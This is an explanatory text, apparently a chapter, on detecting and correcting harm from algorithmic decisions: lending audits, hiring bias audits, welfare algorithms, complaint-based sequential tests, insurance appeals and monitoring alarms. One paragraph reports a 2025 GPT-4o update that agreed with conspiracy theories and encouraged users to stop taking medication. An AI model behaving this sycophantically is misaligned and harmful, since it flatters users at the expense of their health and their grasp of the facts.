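Coots and colleagues considered other explanations for the gaps. Lower risk does not explain the lower returns on loans to Black borrowers and men, because both were among the riskier groups. A cautious lender wants a higher return from riskier borrowers, and this lender's own target returns for the two groups were among the highest. The gaps also remained when the researchers accounted for the possibility that Black borrowers and men shop around more and accept only good offers. They used 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what the returns would have been if every approved applicant had accepted the loan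 they first asked for, although this estimate had to extrapolate from people who did take out loans.

They traced at least part of the gaps to poor calibration. The lender withheld its risk score, so they trained their own model on the same variables, without race or sex. Their model underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overestimated women's, but was well calibrated for men and for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. This result comes from a reconstruction of the lender's model, but the lender's actual prices support it. At the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

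Adding race and sex to the reconstructed model corrected its calibration for every group. The AUC barely moved, from 0.665 to 0.667, so a lender that judged its models by AUC would have seen almost no reason to make the change. But the change would have affected many applicants:

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 points | +0.8 points |
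| White, Hispanic and Asian | About +1 point | Little change |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | Little change |

US law forbids lenders to use race or sex in this way. Coots and colleagues see a conflict between two ideas of fairness: lenders should ignore race and sex, and they should charge equally risky people the same price. The second idea is easier to defend for women, who were paying for risk they did not pose. For Black applicants, it would mean fewer loans and higher interest rates. The researchers suggest that Black applicants may be riskier because they have fewer relatives and friends who can help when money is short. A lender that priced in that risk would charge people for an existing disadvantage. However, a cheaper loan is a mixed benefit for someone likely to default on it.

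The test covers only pricing. A lender could refuse half its Black applicants at random and price the other half fairly, and its returns would still look equal across groups. The audit also covers only one lender, although other researchers have found similar errors in consumer credit scores. These loans ran through the pandemic, which hurt some groups' incomes more than others', so part of the gap could come from a shock that no lender could have foreseen in 2019.

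### Inferring race from names and addresses

US lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race except on mortgages, so the platform estimated it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people with each surname, then adjusts them for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

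Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. A woman with that surname lives in an area that is home to 10 in every 100,000 Black Americans but 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. Her address multiplies the odds that she is Black by ten, so the estimated probability rises from 50% to 91%. This assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race. The platform estimated sex separately, from first names.

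Coots and colleagues used these probabilities as weights, so her loan would count as 0.91 of a loan to a Black borrower and 0.09 of a loan to a white one. The results were similar when they instead gave each person the most likely label. The platform could not estimate race for 14.6% of borrowers or sex for 17.0%.

Errors in the labels usually shrink the measured gap, because they mix the groups together. Let a be the share of people labelled Black who are Black, and b the share of people labelled white who are Black. If the errors are random and there are only these two groups, then

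measured gap = true gap × (a − b)

With a = 70% and b = 5%, a true gap of 1.5 percentage points would appear as about 1.0.

But the errors are probably not random. BISG tends to miss Black people who live in mostly white areas. If those people are better off than other Black borrowers, the borrowers BISG identifies as Black will be poorer than the group as a whole, and the gap in default rates could look too large. Coots and colleagues, however, think the true gaps may be larger than the ones they report, citing recent work showing that inferred race can greatly understate disparities. That is plausible, but confirming it for this lender would require a sample of borrowers who had stated their own race.

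### New York City's bias audits

In hiring, the best-known legal requirement to compare groups is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check each tool every year, and must publish a summary of the audit.

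The auditor calculates adverse impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the group with the highest selection rate as the reference. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The audit does not cover age or disability, or whether the people selected did the job well.

If a tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the employer's real cut-off. Suppose the 400 applicants to the warehouse company in the earlier example include 200 men and 200 women. If 104 men and 96 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 0.92. But the recruiter only has time to open the top 30 applications. Of these, 21 are from men and 9 are from women, so the ratio at the real cut-off is 0.43.

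*Null Compliance* reports that students checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about a tool. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, has decided that it does not apply, or uses no such tool.

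In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the city had found one. The difference suggests that the city's reviews missed many breaches, though the 17 are unconfirmed. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the city did little checking on its own initiative and has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

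### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a welfare algorithm, more thoroughly than New York's law requires. The city built it to pick out applications that needed investigating for errors or fraud. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw gained access to the project and published an account of it in 2025.

The city compared how often the model flagged people in each group who had done nothing wrong. It had left sensitive details such as nationality and sex out of the model's inputs, but the first version still wrongly flagged non-Dutch people more often than Dutch nationals. The developers then gave different weights to the past cases in the training data, and the gap almost disappeared in tests.

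In 2023 the city tried the corrected model for three months on about 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems, and the city abandoned it.

An invented example shows how a corrected bias can return in another form when the mix of applicants changes. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of honest applicants who live alone and 40% of those who share a home. In the past cases, a third of both men and women shared a home, so the model wrongly flagged 20% of each. If two-thirds of the women who apply during the pilot share a home, the same model wrongly flags 30% of women, while the rate for men stays at 20%. Reweighting the past cases balances errors among the people in those cases but doesn't guarantee the same balance among later applicants.

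A pilot of this size can detect only fairly large gaps. With 800 honest applicants in each group, a 10-point gap (30% versus 20%) has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If one group had only 80 people, the margin would be about 10 points, as large as the gap. A city that wants to protect small minorities would need to run the comparison for longer or combine several years of results.

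### US disparate-impact law in late 2026

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. A policy has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason. Laufer and colleagues describe the steps in a disparate-impact case. A rejected applicant first shows a gap in selection rates. The company can reply that its policy serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would meet the need equally well with a smaller gap.

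Algorithms make the last step more important, because equally accurate models can select different people. Two models might each be wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants, but one approves 30% of women and 40% of men while the other approves 35% and 38%. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the model with the smallest possible gap between groups is computationally intractable in general. But in their tests on real data, training many random variants sometimes reduced the gap without leaving the company worse off. They also warn that somebody can almost always find a model that looks better on past data, so a court has to judge whether it would still be better on new applicants.

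**Credit.** The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, had recognised disparate impact since 1977. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the concept. The CFPB then issued a rule removing it from Regulation B, although most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

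The CFPB argues that the act bans discrimination "on the basis of" a protected trait, and that these words do not refer to a policy's effects (summarised in KPMG, 2026). The bureau's opponents argue that Congress intended an effects test. NCLC, a consumer-law group helping to challenge the rule, notes that the old regulation cited the legislative history as evidence of this intent. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, the Supreme Court may well side with the bureau because the act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims.

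Fair-housing groups and two firms that test lending models filed the first of two ongoing lawsuits in Washington in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second case on 29 October.

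If a lender like the one in the audit did not intend its pricing gaps, they probably do not violate the new Regulation B, but correcting them by adding race and sex to the model would still be illegal. The Fair Housing Act and state laws have not changed, so mortgage lenders and lenders in some states still have to consider disparate impact. In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, employment and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

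**Hiring.** Disparate impact has a firmer legal basis in employment, because Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. An agency cannot remove it by reinterpreting the statute, so the administration is relying on the Constitution instead. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the government on the law, concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had adopted an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, including in the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* gives the main argument, which is that employers who could be liable for unequal results, whatever their intentions, would feel pressure to discriminate by race to even out those results.

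Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, argues the opposite in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). Her test for any screening tool is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain, so a law that required proof of intent would miss much of the harm.

Both arguments are partly right. An employer that fears a ratio below 0.8 can easily raise it by adjusting who gets selected, without checking whether its test works. But a low ratio is only enough to start a case, and an employer can defend itself by showing that its test predicts job performance. Data on how recruits later perform would therefore help honest employers as well as rejected applicants, although supervisors' ratings can also be biased.

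On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the Uniform Guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the agency also voted 2–1 that day to stop collecting large employers' yearly counts of workers by race, ethnicity and sex. The chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that companies had misused the data to favour some groups, and that the agency can still subpoena figures when it investigates. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, replied that "Erasing data won't erase discrimination." The yearly counts covered employees, not applicants, so they could not show whether a particular hiring model was biased, but they helped investigators decide where to look.

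Title VII has not changed. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not end private lawsuits or claims under state law. If an employer stops calculating adverse impact ratios, a rejected applicant's lawyer could still calculate them and present them in court.

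## Complaints, appeals and reports from the people affected

The people a system affects can describe harms that comparisons between groups miss because nobody chose to measure them. The warehouse company could see from its payroll data that four recruits had left, and any of the four could have told it about the last bus. Reports can also come from people whose outcomes the organisation never sees. An applicant who is refused a loan makes no repayments for the lender to study, but she can still complain that it misread her payslip.

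In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it agreeing with conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that the company had not identified the problem before release. They also think it was lucky that the fault was easy to demonstrate and often funny, so examples spread quickly. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe delusions that seemed to have developed over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those accounts did not lead to a similarly quick correction, partly because the problem was harder to fix and perhaps also because each one read as an individual story.

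### Why most harm goes unreported

People can report a harmful AI decision only if they know that AI was involved. A rejected job applicant may get the same email whether a recruiter read the CV or a model ranked it too low for anyone to open.

People also cannot see how others fared. In the audit of personal loans, no woman could have told from her own account that the lender was overcharging women relative to men. Dai and colleagues cite research in which people who tested algorithms were unsure whether what they saw was harmful, because they did not know what others had experienced.

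Someone who suspects a problem may not know where to report it, or may find the form too long. Some specialists at workshops held by Rao and colleagues did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to a security flaw. A patient recovering from a broken hip is less likely to find the right office, and may not want to antagonise the hospital or insurer she depends on.

The number of reports is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. There could be 50 complaints whether 60 people were harmed or 5,000. But looking at who complains can still be informative.

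### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of people

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a system harms one group more than others, using only reports and the make-up of the population. Suppose 2,000 of a lender's 10,000 applicants are over 60, and 70 of the 200 people who report an unfair refusal are over 60. People over 60 then make up 20% of applicants and 35% of those reporting, so their share of reports is 1.75 times their share of applicants.

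That could mean that the lender treats older applicants worse, or only that they complain more readily. To separate the two, let Y be a harm, R a report and G the group. The number of reports per harm is ρ = P(R) / P(Y) for everyone and ρ_G = P(R | G) / P(Y | G) for the group. Mistaken reports count in both. The group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the average rate:

RR = P(Y | G) / P(Y) = [P(R | G) / P(R)] × (ρ / ρ_G)

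By Bayes' rule, the term in square brackets equals P(G | R) / P(G), which is the group's share of reports divided by its share of the population. If that ratio is at least β, and the group files at most b times as many reports per harm as the average, then

RR ≥ β / b

If older applicants over-report by no more than 25%, their relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4. So if the lender wrongly refuses 5% of all applicants, it wrongly refuses at least 7% of those over 60.

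The reports alone are not enough to estimate b, so its value has to be justified with other evidence, such as a survey of people who did and did not complain. If b could be as high as 1.75, the bound falls to 1 and the complaints are not evidence of unequal harm.

The test can also miss harm to a group whose members are less likely to know that AI was involved or to complain about it. If older applicants suffered harm at twice the average rate but filed half the average number of reports per harm, their share of reports would match their share of applicants.

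### Testing after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and an administrator would want to act as soon as a pattern is clear. But rerunning an ordinary statistical test after each report increases the risk of a false alarm, and eventually one is almost certain. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which allow for repeated checking. They limit the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group to 10%, however long the test runs.

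One of their methods works like gambling. For each group, an imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets that the group's share of reports is above the limit, which is β times its share of the population. Suppose that limit is 20%. With a certain size of bet, the money grows by 40% after each report from the group and shrinks by 10% after each report from anyone else. If the group's true share is 20%, the bettor breaks even on average:

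0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1

If the true share is 50%, the $1 typically grows to $290 after about 50 reports. A bettor with no advantage has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching $290, so setting the alarm at $290 for each of 29 groups keeps the total chance of a false alarm to at most 10%. The actual method adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.

The other two methods, both called Z-tests, count the group's reports and raise an alarm when the count exceeds the limit by a large enough margin. The finite-sample version requires a wide margin and is valid from the first report. The asymptotic version uses a narrower margin that is strictly valid only with a very large number of reports, so the researchers ignored any alarm before the 25th report.

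### Heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination

Dai and colleagues first tried the methods on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the US government's database of possible vaccine side effects. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, took the population shares from government vaccination figures, and replayed the 2021 reports in order. The table gives the number of reports each method needed and the date of the last one:

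| Method | Men 18–29, β = 2 | Men 18–29, β = 3 | Boys 12–17, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic Z-test | 34 (22 February) | 70 (30 March) | 256 (10 May) |
| Betting | 61 (23 March) | 80 (5 April) | 241 (8 May) |
| Finite-sample Z-test | 69 (28 March) | 111 (20 April) | 530 (30 May) |

All three methods flagged young men first. The later dates for boys are unsurprising, because regulators authorised vaccination for 12- to 15-year-olds only in May.

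The researchers chose β = 2 by assuming that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the population's average rate of reporting. Under this assumption, if a group's reports exceed that level, some must reflect real cases.

The results suggest that a routine test could have identified the affected group early, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, and the order of the reports also helped. When they shuffled the reports 100 times, the finite-sample test flagged a group by the 100th report in only about 20 of the trials, the betting method in about 80, and the asymptotic test in all 100.

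VAERS also has advantages that a complaints system for AI would probably lack. The government knows roughly who was vaccinated. Manufacturers and health professionals must file certain reports, so the system does not depend entirely on patients.

### Simulated complaints about mortgages

The second trial used public data on 2019 mortgage applications to three of the largest US lenders. The researchers counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, meaning modest debt payments relative to income. Some of those refusals may have been sound for other reasons. The researchers compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

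Nobody had filed complaints, so the researchers simulated them under three assumptions about which refused applicants would report. The data put applicants in four bands of financial health, and the second column gives the share who report in each band, from healthiest to weakest. The other figures are averages for the betting method over 100 random orders, with the true relative risk of the first group it flagged:

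| Who reports | Share reporting | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the financially healthy | 90%, 50%, 30%, 10% | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 100% in every band | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly the financially weak | 10%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

(In one of the 100 trials behind the 16,425, the method had not raised an alarm after 40,000 reports.)

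The betting method found groups with clearly higher risk even when most complaints came from people who had not suffered the harm. The asymptotic test was faster but less dependable. With β = 1.6 and complaints mostly from financially weak people, it raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the first group it flagged had a relative risk of only 1.05.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. If everyone who is refused a mortgage files a complaint, the group that over-reports most does so by a factor of 2.3. To guarantee a relative risk of 1.2 for any flagged group, β would have to be 1.2 × 2.3 = 2.76, well above any value the researchers tried. They needed the full public mortgage data to confirm that the flagged groups were at higher risk, so an administrator who had only complaints could not check this.

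If two groups are equally over-represented, both kinds of test also tend to flag the smaller one later, because it supplies fewer reports.

### Turning reports into action

In June 2025 Dai, Raji and colleagues first posted their broader proposal, aggregated individual reporting. Anyone affected by a particular system could report a bad experience. An administrator would analyse the reports together as they arrived, and certain patterns would lead to action. The researchers know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

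How well a reporting scheme works depends largely on who runs it. A developer can correct its own model quickly, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. A hospital that buys an AI tool cannot rewrite it, but can change how staff use it and pressure the vendor. One hospital system collected clinicians' comments on an AI scribe, which drafts notes from appointments, and found types of error that may affect patient safety. An outside group can go to the press or the courts, but it has little information beyond the reports and may run out of money.

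Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaints database. The bureau forwards each complaint to the company, which has to respond. This can help the person who complained, but it treats each case separately. Academics who analysed the complaints together found troubling trends, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from them.

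Statistics can be harder for a company to dismiss than individual stories. FairFare, a tool that gathers pay data from ride-hailing drivers, helped drivers organise and influenced legislation. But when the non-profit Mozilla collected reports of recommended YouTube videos that people regretted watching, YouTube responded publicly but did not say whether it had changed its algorithm.

A company's rivals or an online campaign could also flood an open reporting system with false reports, as happens with product reviews. If the administrator has access to decision records, checking a random sample of reports against them would help.

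### Appeals and the nH Predict lawsuit

When a person appeals a decision, someone reviews the case again, so the complaint gets checked. The best-known dispute over what appeals show about an algorithm concerns nH Predict, which estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The tool comes from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. UnitedHealth has used it since 2019 in its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65.

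*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the lead case. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used an AI model with a known 90% error rate to override doctors, because the company expected only about 0.2% of policyholders to appeal.

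UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, who can approve care but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who review each patient's information.

Even if that account is accurate, the tool could affect decisions by influencing which cases coordinators refer. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, cites earlier reporting on internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's projections. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Such a target could let the projections effectively determine how long patients stay, even if a physician signs every refusal.

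A judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract to proceed. These depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The patients' lawyers may learn from these documents how staff used the tool, but they cannot rerun it on past cases because the company did not have to disclose the tool's source code, rules or data.

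The court also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this type of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Because the company started using the contractor and its tool at the same time, the comparison cannot separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of naviHealth's staff and policies.

The court left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. UnitedHealth revised its formal response again in September 2026, filing a *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). Potter says that Humana, another large insurer that used the tool, faces a similar lawsuit.

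### Why a high reversal rate is not an error rate

The alleged 90% is the share of refusals that federal administrative law judges reversed on appeal, according to BenefitsPRO (2023). Patients reach such a judge only after losing earlier rounds of appeal, so these cases are few and unusual. The 0.2% is also doubtful for Medicare Advantage. It matches a 2021 figure that Healthcare Dive attributes to KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, but KFF's own figures for Medicare Advantage are far higher.

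KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) analyses data that insurers must send to the government about prior authorisation, the approval a plan requires before it pays for certain care. Insurers refused 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals. UnitedHealth had the highest refusal rate among the large insurers, at 12.8%. The data do not show which decisions involved AI.

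If a is the share of refusals that people appeal, v the share of those that insurers reverse, and u the share of the remaining refusals that they would have reversed on appeal, then the share of all refusals that would not survive an appeal is

e = av + (1 − a)u

With the 2024 figures, e = 0.093 + 0.885u. Nobody observes u, so e could be anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%. If people appealed at random, e would be about 81%. If nearly everyone with a good case appealed and the rest did not, e would be close to 9%. The lawsuit's figures of 90% and 0.2% put almost no limit on e, which could then be anywhere from 0.2% to 99.98%.

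Even e would not be the algorithm's error rate. KFF notes that some requests may have failed at first because they lacked the right documents, in which case both the refusal and the reversal could have been reasonable. An insurer can also wrongly uphold a refusal, and its mistaken approvals never lead to appeals. A reversal shows only that the insurer agreed to pay, and by then the patient may have gone home without care or paid for it privately.

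Reversal rates also depend on the rules for appeals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports figures from large insurers showing that in 2025 they reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in private Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, an independent reviewer automatically examines any refusal the insurer upholds. According to KFF, government inspectors have suggested that this encourages insurers to look more carefully at the first appeal. A high reversal rate can therefore partly reflect a better appeals process.

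The new disclosure rules require insurers to report percentages but not the number of appeals. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of its decisions on appeal may have rejected a thousand appeals or received none.

To estimate u, the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong, an insurer or regulator could ask independent physicians to review a random sample of them. If the physicians judged 120 out of 400 to be wrong, u would be 30%, and e, the share of all refusals that were wrong, would be about 36%, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points. To learn anything about nH Predict, the insurer or regulator would also need its prediction for each case and a similar sample of refusals made without it.

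### Device reports and incident databases

In the United States, the law requires medical device manufacturers to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals must also report some events, and patients and clinicians can report voluntarily. A report typically identifies the product and describes the event, and the FDA makes the reports public. The system covers AI tools that count as medical devices, such as software that detects bleeding in brain scans. It would not normally cover an insurer's tool for predicting the length of a patient's stay.

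Such reports work best when a device fails visibly, as when a pump delivers ten times the right dose. Suppose instead that a software update raises the share of bleeds a detection tool misses from 5% to 8%. That is 30 more misses for every 1,000 patients with bleeds, and if those patients are spread across 100 hospitals, most hospitals will see none of the extra misses. A hospital that does see one may blame the radiologist or treat it as an error to be expected from the tool. The reports also don't include how many scans the tool read, so a sudden rise in reports could just mean that more hospitals had bought it.

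Public AI incident databases cover a wider range of systems but collect less about each. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news stories worldwide, and researchers at MIT classify incidents by type of risk. These databases are useful for learning what can go wrong, but Rao and colleagues quote a finding that each uses its own criteria, and some of their workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends too heavily on news coverage. A rise in recorded incidents could therefore come from more harm, more news coverage of AI or a broader definition of an incident.

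Even taken together, the entries also rarely provide evidence about any one system. Dai and colleagues give the example of an entry about New Orleans police using facial recognition software that the city had banned. The entry documents this misuse, but not how often the software identified the wrong person.

Diffuse harm seldom gives journalists a story to report. Patients ranked by the care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness had no reason to know it existed. A sick patient whose score was slightly too low was never offered extra nursing. The harm became news only after Obermeyer and colleagues published their study.

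## Acting on evidence of harm: alarms, corrections and legal duties

Evidence that a system is hurting people only helps them if someone changes the system. Suppose a lender makes 200 loans a month, and normally 2% of borrowers (the baseline) are in serious arrears within six months. The lender sets a threshold, the number of cases at which someone has to act, and decides who that person is and whether they can pause the model.

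When arrears cross the threshold, the investigator first checks whether the rise came from the lender matching its records better or from a new branch bringing in riskier applicants. If neither explains it, the decision records may show that the rise began with a new version of the model. The investigator can then run the old version on the same applications and see which decisions differ.

The lender can go back to the old version of the model, tighten the cut-off, send doubtful cases to staff or stop using the model. Afterwards it has to check that arrears fell, and compensate the borrowers it has already harmed.

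Alarms have to be based on records of many cases, because staff rarely see enough cases to detect harm themselves. Sánchez notes that the first Epic Sepsis Model was in routine use before anyone recognised how poorly it performed, partly because clinicians see its alerts one patient at a time.

An alarm that compares outcomes with a baseline taken after launch can only detect that a system is getting worse. The health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness would never have set off such an alarm, because it had underestimated Black patients' needs from the start.

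### How long it takes to see a rise from 2% to 3%

A more exact version of the earlier rule of thumb for trial sizes also works for comparing two periods. If the harm rate rises from p₁ to p₂, the number of decisions needed in each period is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the same 80% chance of detection as before. For a rise from 2% to 3%, n is about 3,800. At 200 loans a month, the lender needs 19 months of loans after the change, then another six months for the last arrears to appear. Over those 19 months it makes about 38 loans that go wrong because of the change.

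| Harm rate rises from 2% to | Decisions needed in each period | Months at 200 a month | Months at 2,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 13,800 | 69 | 7 |
| 3% | 3,800 | 19 | 2 |
| 4% | 1,140 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 590 | 3 | 0.3 |

A lender with many years of steady records can treat the 2% as known and compare only the new loans with it, which requires about 1,750 loans, or nine months. But if the rise affects only borrowers over 60, who take out 40 of the 200 loans each month, the original comparison would take eight years.

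### Late alarms and false alarms

The lender could count the cases in each month's loans and raise an alarm when there are too many, rather than wait 19 months before looking. With 200 loans a month and a 2% rate, it expects four cases, but chance alone will sometimes produce eight.

| Alarm when there are | Average time between false alarms at 2% | Average wait for an alarm at 3% |
|---|---|---|
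| 7 or more cases in a month | 9 months | 2.5 months |
| 8 or more | 20 months | 4 months |
| 9 or more | 4 years | 7 months |
| 10 or more | 11 years | 12 months |

An alarm set at eight cases gives a much earlier warning than the 19-month comparison, but it has a 62% chance of at least one false alarm over those 19 months. After several false alarms, staff may stop investigating properly. An alarm set at ten cases almost never sounds falsely, but about 25 extra borrowers fall into arrears before it sounds.

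A running total does better because it remembers earlier months. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. If x is the number of cases in a month, the lender updates its total S by

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 5)

and sounds the alarm when S reaches 7. Five is roughly halfway between the four cases expected at 2% and the six expected at 3%. Suppose five months bring 6, 7, 6, 7 and 6 cases. No month reaches eight, but the total goes 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and the alarm sounds. On average this rule gives a false alarm about once in ten years and detects the rise to 3% in about seven months. The single-month rule with a similar false-alarm rate takes 12. (The sequential tests on complaints in the previous section also build up evidence this way.)

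The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If an analyst only checks the records, a false alarm every 20 months takes little of the analyst's time. But a false alarm that switches off a tool doctors rely on could hurt patients. An organisation can therefore use a low threshold for investigating and a higher one for withdrawing the system, unless the harm is so severe that a single case should stop it.

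Normal variation also limits how tight an alarm threshold can be. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, describes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose AUC stayed around 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 between periods. An alarm set at 0.68 would have gone off even though the tool's overall performance was stable.

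### Redress for people already affected

Correcting a model protects future applicants but doesn't help people it has already harmed. To compensate them, the organisation has to find them, work out how the error harmed them and contact them.

Correcting harm is easiest when a specific fault changed specific decisions. Suppose a wrong credit score led a lender to charge 11% instead of 9% on a four-year loan of $14,000. The borrower overpays by about $13 a month, or roughly $650 over the life of the loan. If the lender saved the inputs and model version, it can rerun every affected application and refund the difference.

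When the only evidence of harm is a higher arrears rate, the lender may not know whom to compensate. If 3% of 3,800 borrowers are in arrears, that is about 114 people, 76 of whom would have been in arrears at the old rate of 2%. No test on the total can show which 38 the model harmed. The lender could pay all 114 full redress or a third of it each. Full redress costs three times as much, but it fully compensates everyone the model harmed.

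Some losses cannot be undone. A person refused a loan may have already borrowed elsewhere at twice the interest rate, and a hospital cannot reverse a delay in a patient's treatment. An employer can invite a wrongly rejected applicant to apply again, but someone else now has the original job.

In Britain, customers who can't settle a complaint with a financial firm can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service. A&O Shearman's *UK FOS response to FCA on the long-term impact of AI* (2026) reports that more consumers are using AI in their complaints, and that the ombudsman thinks it can help them organise a case and overcome language barriers. AI could lead people to complain who otherwise wouldn't have, but only if they know something went wrong. A firm that discovers a fault through its own records can write to the affected customers who don't know.

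### How many hospitals check their models

The latest detailed figures on local checks in US hospitals are from a 2024 survey by the American Hospital Association. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives these shares of the hospitals that used such models:

| Check | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, for all or most models | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Bias, for all or most models | 45% | 56.9% |
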